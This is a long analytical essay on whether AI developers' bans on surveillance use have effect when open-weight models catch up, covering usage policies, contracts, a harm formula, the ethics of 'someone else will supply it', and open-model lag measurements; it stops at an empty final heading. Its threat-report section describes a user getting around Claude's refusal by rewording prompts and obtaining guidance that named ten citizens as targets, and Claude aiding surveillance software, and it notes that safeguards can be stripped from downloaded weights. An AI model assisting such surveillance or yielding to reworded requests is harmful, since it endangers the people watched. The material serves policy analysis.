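# Do AI developers' restrictions on surveillance use matter if open models soon catch up?

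## The question and the background it needs

Several AI developers forbid customers to use their models for some or all kinds of surveillance. As of September 2025, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, had recently declined requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) cites two unnamed senior officials, who said the company declined because it would make no exception for tasks such as surveillance of US citizens.

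The contractors could still ask one of Anthropic's competitors, or wait for a model of similar ability that anyone can download and run, which tends to appear some months later. If either option is quick and good enough, the refusal changes little except which model they use. Otherwise, some surveillance starts late, costs more, or never happens. People who disagree about the value of a refusal mostly disagree about which of these situations the customer is in.

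Contractors also need permission to use a model. The officials told Albergotti that in some cases Claude was the only top-tier model cleared for top-secret work, so a contractor could have had a capable substitute that it was not allowed to use. Claude's advantage did not last. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, dated 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive refused to drop a contract limit on mass domestic surveillance. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The next day OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own agreement for classified work. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out the limits in that agreement.

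### How a developer restricts use

A use restriction is a developer's limit on what customers may do with its model. The broadest form is a usage policy, a set of rules for everyone who uses the product. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to direct customers and to people who reach Claude through cloud companies and resellers. Only the developer enforces these rules. Anthropic has a team that monitors use, and the company can warn a suspected violator, slow or limit the account, or cut it off. Enforcement therefore depends on the developer being able to see what the customer is doing. Emre Kazim, who co-heads a company selling AI governance tools, pointed out in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, surveillance and the next frontier of AI privacy* (2025) that a government agency may use a model in ways its provider can neither see nor audit.

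A contract term binds a single customer and can be stricter or looser than the general policy. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its limits for certain governments. The Pentagon accepted a clause under which OpenAI's system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". If the developer finds out that a customer has broken such a term, it can end the contract. OpenAI therefore serves the model only from the cloud, so the Pentagon never holds a copy, and runs classifiers, which are programs that check for violations. Security-cleared OpenAI staff also take part in the work.

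A developer bans an account after finding that its user has broken the rules, so the user keeps whatever the model has already produced. The developer must also recognise the same person when they return under another name.

Developers train models to refuse certain requests. A refusal takes effect at once and needs no investigator, but it is easy to get around. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of Claude, describes a user linked to China's security services who asked for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but the user tried again with different prompts and obtained guidance naming ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. Claude also refused two Iranian units when they asked outright for profiles or propaganda, but it complied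 with many of their requests for surveillance software.

A large customer can try to negotiate for a model that refuses fewer requests. The US military asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to documents cited in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

### The current wording

The two companies restrict surveillance differently. Anthropic's policy says users may not "target or track a person or their property without that person's consent". ConductAtlas, a third-party tracker, dates the current version to 12 November 2026. The rule explicitly includes facial recognition and predictive policing. It also covers "analysis of previously collected data", so it applies even if a customer gathers the records first and uses Claude only afterwards. The policy separately bars users from building or improving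 surveillance tools. It allows fraud checks that people have agreed to, anonymised analysis and journalism. The officials who spoke to Albergotti in 2025 had complained that the terms were vague, but the current text lists forbidden activities one by one.

OpenAI relies more on case-by-case approval. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit facial recognition databases built without consent and live biometric identification in public places. The main rule for police, military and intelligence customers bars use for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval", which lets the company grant exceptions to particular partners for particular uses.

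Approved partners still face a ban on mass domestic surveillance, which OpenAI defined in principles published with *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). The definition covers a government's "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring" of people within its jurisdiction, retaliation against people for exercising their rights, and the inference of sensitive traits in order to disadvantage people. A very large monitoring programme could fall outside the words "unauthorized or unconstrained" if a legislature had approved it and set limits on it.

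Both companies protect foreigners less when the customer is the US government. Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work, and OpenAI does not exclude intelligence operations as a category. So the refusals that have caused most of the argument in Washington concern surveillance of a country's own residents. The account bans have mostly affected users tied to foreign states, who had no negotiated contracts.

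### What AI adds to surveillance

Security agencies can record far more than their staff can read or listen to. Language models let agencies process more of this material. Together with speech recognition, they turn calls into searchable transcripts. They also translate, sort messages by topic or political leaning, write profiles of individuals, and match records about one person across separate files. Vision models extend this to photographs and camera footage, so an operator can search for a particular vehicle or banner instead of watching hours of video.

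The clearest examples come from Anthropic's threat report. One account, which the company ties to the commercial surveillance vendor S2T, gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time. Claude returned the posters' location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating for each finding. An Iranian organisation analysed 155,216 tweets and produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. An operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur fighters there. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. A Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups had shrunk from many teams of analysts to one office that produced thousands of investigations a month.

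Amodei worries most about the linking of records. He argues that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a full picture of a person's life, automatically and for very many people. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, since banned, who wanted help with a proposal for a similar system. It would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by people classed as high-risk and Uyghur-related. The user asked only for the proposal, and OpenAI could not establish whether anyone built the system.

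On this evidence, AI mainly lowers the cost of state surveillance. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Sabin (2026), in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, that AI makes surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. That is still a large change for anyone an agency used to ignore for lack of staff. The cases are a poor guide to how common the practice is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and each provider sees only its own platform.

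People also use models to build surveillance systems. Anthropic found that a single consultant in Mali used Claude to build an interception platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. A ban immediately affects an agency that uses a model to read its intercepts, because it needs the model every day. But if the agency used the model to write its software, it keeps that software, and a later ban stops only further design work.

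Restricting the analysis of data does not stop governments from collecting it. They tap networks, install cameras and buy data. The US Department of Homeland Security, for example, buys location data derived from advertisements on mobile phones, according to a 404 Media investigation described by Gizmodo. In the Syrian case, the operator used other tools to extract chatter from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, then gave the results to Claude. An agency that loses access to a model still has the data it collected and can analyze this year's phone calls with next year's model, so a delay in analysis protects people less than a delay in collection would.

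Hacking into phones and computers is a separate case because it depends on finding flaws in software, and AI companies restrict it under their rules on cyberattacks.

### Open and closed models, delay and displacement

Customers can use a closed model only through its developer or a licensed host, who can monitor them and cut them off. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its parameters, or weights, are available to all. These are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Many people call such models "open source", but developers often withhold the training data and code (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). For surveillance, access to the weights matters more than access to the data or code.

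Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall them. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards by training it further, or bypass them with prompts. Licence terms still apply, but they are weak. Özcan and colleagues cite the Chinese military's alleged use of Meta's models, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. The developer can therefore enforce hardly any of the forms of restriction described above after a model has been downloaded.

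The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model reaching the same level. A customer refused by a developer cares more about the effective lag, which is the time it takes to get an adequate substitute from any source, open or closed. The effective lag can be zero if a competitor agrees to serve the customer the same day. It can also be longer than the open-weight lag if the customer needs months to buy chips, hire engineers or obtain security clearance for the new system.

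Suppose a police force loses access to its model in January because of a developer's restriction, then resumes the same monitoring in March with another supplier's model. The two-month gap is delay, meaning use that happens later than it would have without the restriction. The resumed monitoring is displacement, meaning use that continues through a different supplier, product or country. The restriction's marginal effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. In this case, that is two months of monitoring the force did not do, plus whatever the new system does worse or at higher cost. If the force had been about to change supplier in January anyway, the marginal effect is close to zero.

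### Why the record of spyware controls bears on AI

AI developers' refusals to allow surveillance use are recent, so there is little evidence yet of their effects. Older attempts to keep other surveillance technology from governments faced the same problem that buyers had money, patience and a choice of sellers.

Commercial spyware is software that companies sell, mostly to governments, for secretly taking data from phones and computers. An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is an agreement among 42 states on common lists of weapons and of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member applies the lists through its own law and decides which licences to grant. An entity listing is narrower because it applies to a named company. When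 the US Commerce Department puts a company on its Entity List, anyone who wants to supply that company with US-origin items needs a licence. The company can still sell to its customers, but it has trouble buying American technology. The department listed NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, in 2021.

These markets overlap with the AI market. For example, journalists documented S2T's surveillance products in 2023, using a brochure from leaked Colombian military files, before Anthropic banned the S2T account.

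Spyware, however, depends on its vendor in a way that a downloaded model does not. It gets into a phone through flaws in the phone's software. Apple and Google keep repairing those flaws, so the vendor must keep finding or buying new ones, and customers rely on its updates and technical support. If the vendor is cut off, the spyware its customers already own begins to fail. Downloaded weights do not improve, and running them takes suitable chips, but a model that can sort intercepted messages today will sort them equally well in five years without a vendor's help. Cameras and network-monitoring equipment are more like downloaded weights, since much of what a government has installed keeps running after sales stop.

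The instruments also differ. Export controls and entity listings are legal measures that bind every supplier within a state's reach, whereas a use restriction binds one company. Both differences suggest that controls on spyware should work better than a single developer's refusal. Cases where spyware controls only moved buyers to another seller are therefore evidence against the effectiveness of use restrictions, while successes against spyware would apply only partly to AI.

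The developer of a closed model can monitor its use and cut off access within minutes, whereas a customs office can't do this with equipment that has already left the country. This control works only while the customer still needs the closed model.

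## What a refusal is worth in theory when others catch up

How much a refusal achieves depends on how many users it stops, what those users can do without the model, how much harm they would have done with it, and how long they wait for something as good. Multiplying the four gives a rough measure:

**Harm averted = p × (1 − s) × h × L**

The formula is an illustration made for this reference, not a published model, and all the numbers put into it below are hypothetical.

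Here h is the harm that users would do with the model in one month, in arbitrary units. The share of users whom the refusal stops is p, which excludes anyone who opens a new account, goes through a reseller or rewords the request until the model complies. Stopped users would still do some of the harm with other tools, such as keyword search, human analysts or a weaker model. That share of the harm is s, so only the remaining 1 − s depends on the refused model. L is the effective lag in months.

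Suppose users in a crowded market would do 100 units of harm a month without a restriction. Half of them evade it, so it can affect only 50 units. The other half already have tools that allow 80% of their harm, so the restriction prevents 10 units a month. A full substitute arrives after four months, by which time the restriction has prevented 40 units.

Now suppose a model has no close rival, the restriction stops 90% of users, their existing tools are useless for the task, and they wait seven months. The refusal averts 0.9 × 1 × 100 × 7 = 630 units, almost sixteen times as much as in the crowded market. Changing the crowded market's inputs one at a time shows where the difference comes from.

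| Situation | p | s | L (months) | Harm averted (h = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded market | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4 | 40 |
| Crowded market, longer lag | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7 | 70 |
| Crowded market, fewer evaders | 0.9 | 0.8 | 4 | 72 |
| Crowded market, no existing substitute | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 200 |
| No close rival | 0.9 | 0 | 7 | 630 |

The quality of the tools users already have matters most here. Removing those tools multiplies the result by five, while the longer lag and the better enforcement each multiply it by less than two. Errors in s also matter most, proportionally, when the existing tools are good. If those tools allow 90% of the harm instead of 80%, the result falls by half, from 40 units to 20. In the case with no rival, the same ten-point error reduces the 630 by only a tenth.

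Both cases set h at 100, but h varies widely among real customers. The consultant in Mali who built an interception platform could do more damage in a week than a jealous ex-partner could do in years. A refusal with a short lag can therefore be worth more than one with a long lag, if it stops a more harmful customer.

The formula also treats the substitute as fixed until an adequate one arrives, but substitutes usually improve gradually. If the users with no existing tools got steadily better ones over the seven months, ending with a full replacement, the refusal would avert about half as much, or 315 units.

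### What sets the length of the lag

The fastest adequate substitute determines L, and it may not be an open-weight model. Suppose an open-weight model with the required ability will appear in seven months, and an agency would then need two more months to buy chips and install it. If a rival company with a closed model could sign a contract and start within one month, the agency's lag, L, is one month. The open-weight route, which takes nine months, matters only if the rival also refuses or lacks the necessary clearance.

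So an agency usually waits no longer than the open-weight lag for a model, but it then needs time to install it. The lag varies by task. Epoch AI, a research group, put it at roughly 5 to 22 months in 2024 figures that Özcan and colleagues cite.

Abilities spread partly because training gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call this the access effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same budget buys a better model each year, so the companies that spend most can stay ahead even as their older abilities spread. A developer might lead for a decade without keeping any single ability to itself for more than a year or two.

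Their basic model covers organisations that train their own systems, which a police force doesn't need to do. Pilz and colleagues also list quicker routes, including paid access to someone else's model, published weights, and theft of weights by a competitor or a state. Any of these can make L much shorter than an estimate based on the trend in training costs.

Adoption time counts towards the delay caused by a refusal only where switching supplier adds to it. An agency might need six months to clean its records, train staff and connect a model to its databases, whichever model it chooses. If adopting the substitute takes eight months in all, the refusal has delayed the agency by only two. If the agency can prepare while it waits, a substitute that arrives in month four may cause no delay, because the agency would not have been ready before month six.

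Established customers are more exposed to a refusal than new ones. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google building its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes it hard to leave even when a rival's model performs about as well. An agency that has built its daily work around one model faces the same problem, so cutting it off can cause more delay than turning away a new customer, although by then the agency will already have used the model.

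### Delay that happens once and delay that continues

Many surveillance tasks have a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model does the job adequately. Once a model transcribes phone calls well enough for an analyst to search them, a better one adds little. An agency that a developer refuses today gets this ability L months late, and after that it loses nothing more from the refusal.

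Pilz and colleagues describe the same pattern as a performance ceiling. Leaders near a ceiling have little room to improve, so everyone else catches up. Their examples include face recognition, where error rates on one US government test had fallen to about 1 in 1,000 by 2023, and content filters, where even a weak language model may catch most of the targeted phrases.

In contests such as trading or litigation, a slight advantage over the opponent can bring most of the reward. Surveillance is somewhat similar when the people being watched adapt. Activists change their vocabulary, move to another app or disguise their writing style, and the agency then needs a model that can handle the new behavior. If it can only get last year's models, it stays behind for as long as open models lag behind closed ones.

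How much this hurts the agency, however, depends on the people it watches, not on the frontier. An agency with a year-old model loses little when it watches villagers who take no precautions, but more when it watches a well-funded exile group that protects itself with the newest closed models.

The benefit of a continuing delay can also add up slowly. Suppose a refusal stops every user and the harm is again 100 units a month. For a task with a fixed threshold, a seven-month delay averts 700 units once. In a contest, if being permanently behind reduces the harm by 20 units a month, averting as much takes 35 months. Both the refusal and the gap between open and closed models would have to last that long.

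Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, draws a related distinction between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed capability. The second kind gets harder to enforce every year because the cost of reproducing the capability keeps falling. She writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Most routine surveillance analysis is probably a fixed capability in this sense, so a refusal would normally cause a one-time delay.

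### Measuring against what would have happened anyway

Estimating s and L means describing a world without the refusal, which nobody can observe. US officials faced the same difficulty when President Biden ordered a study of models with downloadable weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published the study as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, but the study's method does not depend on it.

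NTIA defines marginal risk as the additional risk that open weights introduce compared with closed models or with other technology. A risk must meet three conditions to count:

- It is larger with open weights than with closed ones.
- It is larger than the risk from non-AI tools and from AI models outside the study's definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters. If a search engine does the same damage, the risk is not marginal.
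- It comes from future releases, over and above the models whose weights are already public, because nobody can take those back.

NTIA asked how much releasing a model adds to the risk, and a refusal should be judged by how much withholding a model reduces it. If a model that anyone could download last spring already sorts messages well enough for surveillance, withholding a newer closed model reduces the risk very little.

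This way of counting can mislead when every developer uses it. Each can truthfully report a marginal effect near zero, measured against what all the others supply, even though together they supply the whole market. NTIA warned against one version of this mistake, saying that it is not wise to distribute another unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist.

It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government track the lag between leading closed models and open ones. It also raised the problem that evidence about a model's risks may appear only after its release.

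*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) had set out a more detailed method a few months earlier. An analyst first names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, and then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to that risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and writes down the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies.

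They also applied the method to two kinds of misuse. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low as of early 2024, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged the added risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent to be considerable, because open models let people with no special skill produce images of a particular person and there were few workable defences. Surveillance is likely to be just as mixed, so a single value of s would average over tasks where a refusal has almost no effect and tasks where it has a large one.

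An analyst also needs to state the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow open release to be compared with the present situation or with a hypothetical closed service, but the second comparison requires asking how well the closed service's safeguards work. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* states its baseline explicitly, though for a very different harm. It estimates that open-weight models able to help amateurs make bioweapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world where nobody releases such weights and closed models have strong safeguards. If the closed models leaked, some of those deaths would occur in both worlds, so fewer would be due to open weights.

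A more realistic alternative to refusing a customer than serving it without limits is often a contract with some limits and some monitoring, like the one OpenAI signed with the Pentagon. A refusal averts less harm when compared with such a contract, because the contract would also have prevented some of the harm.

### Using the time a delay buys

A delay also gives other people time to prepare. Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which society knows what bad actors will soon be able to do and can build defences. For cyberattacks, she suggests measures such as training critical infrastructure operators and putting new defensive tools into common software. For biological attacks, she suggests measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She prefers building defences to trying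 indefinitely to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, which she expects to become more intrusive and less effective as the abilities get cheaper.

Others reason similarly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) presents adaptation as a necessary complement to restrictions on what models can do. Pilz and colleagues describe a critical period before a dangerous ability reaches malicious users, and think the success of protective measures depends on how long that period lasts.

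Delaying surveillance capabilities does some good even if defenders don't use the time to prepare, because the harm from surveillance accumulates month by month. For example, the delay has already helped if an agency cannot work out who is leaking to a newspaper until after the story has run. The argument that an unused delay is mostly wasted is convincing for biological attacks, since an engineered pandemic can do similar harm if it starts seven months later.

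But the agency keeps its data and may still identify the source later, in which case some of the harm that the formula counts as averted has only been postponed. If later analysis of the stored data could still cause half of that harm, the 630 units averted for the model with no close rival would shrink to 315. Toner's condition does apply here, because the gain becomes permanent only if someone uses the time before other models catch up, for instance by deleting location records, moving conversations to encrypted services, or getting a person at risk out of the country.

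It is less clear who would organise such defences. Most of the measures on her list need a government to fund or require them, but in the cases that matter most here, the government is doing the surveillance and has little reason to spend the interval protecting people from itself. The work would fall to legislatures, which would seldom finish in seven months, and to courts, companies that hold personal data, and the people under surveillance.

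Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short. AI might advance so fast that several threats arrive together, or a new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much more capable. She suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying wide availability or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. A single company's refusal does little to delay wide availability, but a public dispute about it may help with forecasting, because legislators and the press learn which uses customers are asking for.

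The strongest objections to controlling the spread of AI are about the effort and conflict involved, and they apply less to refusals. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* describes how nuclear non-proliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was enforceable to some degree because weapons need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. A developer can refuse a customer without any such enforcement. The developer loses revenue and perhaps the government's goodwill, but the public loses little, so even a small effect could make the refusal worthwhile.

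### "Someone else will supply it anyway"

A company that expects a rival to replace it may conclude that refusing is pointless. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this defence in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", using the examples of Britain's arms sales to South Africa and a scientist considering a job in chemical weapons research. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did the research, but says, correctly, that another scientist will take the job. Glover observed that a hired killer could say the same. Most people dismiss the argument in that case, but Glover thought that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences would find it very hard to answer.

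Arms exporters still rely on this argument. Justice Everywhere's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* calls it the inconsequence argument and attributes a version to Philip Hammond, a former British foreign secretary.

The argument assumes that another supplier would step in, which may be false. The Campaign Against Arms Trade, a British pressure group, argues in *If we didn't do it, someone else would* that Britain's customers could not easily replace British weapons. Toner encountered the same assumption in the debate over selling advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, where companies warned that China would make the same offer if the United States did not. When her interviewer from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, objected that China could not make the chips, she agreed.

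A supplier who argues that "someone else will" is claiming, in terms of the formula, that s is 1 or that L is 0. That supplier ought to be able to name the substitute and say when it will be ready and how well it will work. Often it is more accurate to say that someone else will supply something somewhat worse and somewhat later, in which case a refusal still makes a small difference.

### Replies that appeal to consequences

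Glover insisted on keeping those two claims apart, and his best-known example concerns small differences. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. The next week the bandits have moral doubts. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, so every bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before.

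*Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on the paper, gives the English terms. The loss of one bean is below the discrimination threshold, the smallest loss anyone could notice. The principle of divisibility assigns each bandit a fraction of the total harm, here a hundredth, whereas the bandits had counted their own shares as zero.

The same principle rules out treating a modest refusal as worth nothing. Forty units may be too little to notice in any one agency's record, but fifty such refusals avert 2,000. Divisibility does not settle the case where someone else fully replaces whoever refuses, though. If another bandit is waiting outside the village to take the place of anyone who stays home, one bandit's decision to stay home leaves the villagers with just as little to eat.

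Full replacement calls for a different reply, based on what the suppliers do together. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly raises the pain of a thousand victims. In the New Statesman's retelling, no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse, yet every victim ends up in agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Shrader-Frechette (1987) discusses his treatment of acts whose individual effects are allegedly imperceptible in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*.

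Suppliers who would replace one another are in a similar position. The agency in the earlier example could move to a rival's closed model in one month or to an open-weight model in nine. If only its present developer refuses, the agency is delayed by one month. If the rival also refuses, it is delayed by nine. The rival's refusal adds eight months, so a company asked to replace a supplier that has refused has more influence than the company that refused first. As long as each expects the other to sell, each can correctly say that its own refusal would achieve little.

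Employees at Google and OpenAI made this argument in February 2026, while the Pentagon was negotiating with both companies. In a letter, more than 200 of them accused the Pentagon of dividing the companies by making each fear that the others would give in (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). They wrote that this strategy works only if none of the companies knows where the others stand. They asked their leaders to "stand together" in refusing domestic mass surveillance (The Decoder, *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*).

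The joint refusal did not last. Google later signed without restrictions on mass AI surveillance, according to a former employee's essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues had noted in another context that analyzing marginal risk can show where companies need to coordinate but cannot make them do it. Even a perfect agreement among closed suppliers would have protected the agency's targets for only nine months in this example, because it would not bind anyone who publishes weights.

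A refusal may also change what other people are willing to do. Glover thought such side effects answered the weapons scientist better than the familiar "what if everyone did that?". A scientist who turns the job down on principle slightly lowers the work's standing among colleagues, can campaign against it without hypocrisy, and is free to do something useful. The replacement who takes the job would probably have done none of this. Similarly, a developer that refuses can use its staff and computing power for other customers, and can lobby for surveillance law without having to explain its own contracts. An agency that then moves to an obscure supplier gets the software but not the respectability of a famous developer's name.

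These effects sometimes reinforce themselves, in what Glover called spirals. A small party that gains votes looks more electable and so gains more, while a currency that people sell loses credibility, so more people sell it. Refusals could spread this way if each one made the next easier to defend to shareholders. They could also collapse if companies saw the first refuser lose its contracts to a competitor. Glover conceded that nobody can predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will move, so the idea is a weak basis for confident claims about norms.

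*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* expresses doubt that campaigning against open releases early, to set a precedent for more dangerous models, is worth the political fights. This doubt applies only partly to a company that turns down its own customer, because doing so causes less conflict than campaigning to stop other people's releases.

Glover did not claim that side effects always justify refusing. An unknown scientist with a large family, no influence over colleagues and no other job prospects might do more good by taking the job. A refusal by Bertrand Russell, unlike most people's, would have made news. By that standard, a leading AI developer is closer to Russell, and a small reseller of someone else's model is closer to the unknown scientist.

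### When refusal removes the only monitor

Refusing can also make things worse. An established argument for British arms sales, which CAAT sets out in order to rebut, is that if Britain refused to sell, less responsible countries would gladly do so, and Britain would lose any restraints it could have attached. With AI, the worry is that an agency refused by a developer will switch to an open-weight model, whose use nobody outside the agency can monitor.

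The technical premise is sound, because developers cannot monitor or withdraw a model once someone has downloaded it. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies hosting open models for others could do some monitoring, but an intelligence service does not need those companies. The public would also have less evidence of how customers use the model. It knows how state-linked users employed Claude because Anthropic could read what they typed, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do.

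The formula can express this if we let s exceed 1. Suppose a customer would do 100 units of harm a month under contract limits and monitoring, but 120 with an unrestricted model. Then s is 1.2, and a refusal that affects half of such customers adds an average of 10 units of harm per customer each month until they would have left the monitored service anyway.

Whether s exceeds 1 depends on how much the monitoring achieves. It achieves little if the agency uses the model on a classified network that the provider cannot audit. It also achieves little if the contract permits the surveillance at issue, because the provider would see lawful bulk analysis and let it continue. Monitoring achieves more with customers who would break the agreed terms and whom the provider could catch.

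A provider that monitors a customer's use also loses its influence once open-weight models are good enough for the task, because a customer who dislikes the limits can then leave. The provider can therefore restrain the customer only for about as long as a refusal could have delayed it. Assuming that open models will catch up almost immediately undermines the argument for serving the customer, who could then escape the monitoring just as quickly. The case for continuing to serve the customer is strongest where it has reasons besides capability to keep the closed model, such as convenience, support or the cost of switching.

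Glover considered a scientist who takes the weapons job to do it slowly and badly. He warned that constant deception is hard to keep separate from the rest of one's life, and that self-disgust may wear down the person's capacity to act morally at all. A company that accepts a surveillance contract to moderate it need not deceive anyone, since it can write the limits into the contract. But it acquires staff, revenue and a reputation that depend on the contract, which make it harder to leave when the customer asks for looser terms.

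### Replies that do not depend on consequences

These calculations don't settle the question for many people who object to helping with mass surveillance. They hold that taking part in a wrong is itself wrong, even if the wrong would have happened without them. On this view a refusal is right even when s is 1 and L is 0, so measurements of the open-weight lag don't affect whether to refuse.

Glover named this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer who urged the honest person, in his Nobel lecture, to let the lie come into the world, and even rule it, but not with his help. The philosopher Bernard Williams tested the idea with a hard case. A traveller in South America finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and learns that if he shoots one himself, they will free the rest. Williams argued that the number of lives saved does not make it obvious that the traveller should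 accept, because people's sense of what they could live with doing is part of their moral integrity. He did not say that the traveller must refuse.

Glover was unpersuaded, because if the traveller refuses, he avoids killing anyone himself but nineteen more people die. The principle also seems to assume that harm done by acting is worse than equal harm allowed by standing aside, which he doubted. He suspected that people confuse judging an act with judging a character. One can admire someone who is unable to pull the trigger and still think the decision was mistaken.

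His criticism is strongest when refusing leaves others worse off, as it does the captives. A developer's refusal does this only if the monitoring would have protected someone. If a substitute fully replaces the developer's model and is no worse, the people under surveillance lose nothing, and the developer keeps its hands clean at its own expense, in lost revenue. Someone who cares only about consequences then has no strong reason to object to the refusal.

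Fairness is a separate reason to refuse. If several companies have given up surveillance contracts, a company that takes one profits from their restraint. Glover accepted this kind of complaint only when the shirker leaves more work for others, as when one of several men pushing a car uphill stops. He saw nothing unfair in not voting when one's party will win anyway, because that adds no work for other voters. One reply, in Pomona College's notes, is that people who care about fairness think it matters even without such a burden. Taking a surveillance contract meets even Glover's narrower test for unfairness, because it makes continued refusal more expensive for the other companies.

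## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The worked examples above used invented lags, mostly of four or seven months. Researchers who measured the open-weight lag in 2025 and 2026 got estimates from about three to ten months. They tested different abilities and disagreed about how close an open model must come to count as having caught up.

### Counting the days

An open-weight model's lag on a test is the time from the date a closed model first scored at least as high to the open-weight model's release.

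*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a recent example. On 4 November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's release. This lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. Nobody had done so by 3 December, when the lag was 93 days.

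These figures measure past lags. A customer that has just lost access to a closed model can use them to estimate how long an open model will take to match it, but only by assuming that the next wait will resemble earlier ones. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points. No open model had reached that score, so nobody could say how long its lead would last.

A lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability, which can be large even when the lag is short if closed models are improving fast. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out in June 2026. But CAISI still found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

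### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing models. Any single benchmark is useful only for a while, because the leading models eventually get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number per model, even when the models took different tests. It uses a technique from educational testing that allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

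**Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

C is the model's capability, which is its index value. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates weaker from stronger models. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. A statistical program estimates all three from the scores alone, so nobody has to decide which benchmarks are hard.

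The gap between two models' scores depends partly on the benchmark's slope. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML a slope of 0.08. On ARC-AGI, a model with an index value of 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, the same two models should score 39% and 59%. The same ten-point advantage on the index therefore produces a gap of 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML, which is a good reason not to judge a lag by one test.

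Only the differences between index values are meaningful, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. At that rate, eight points is about seven months of progress.

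### The estimates side by side

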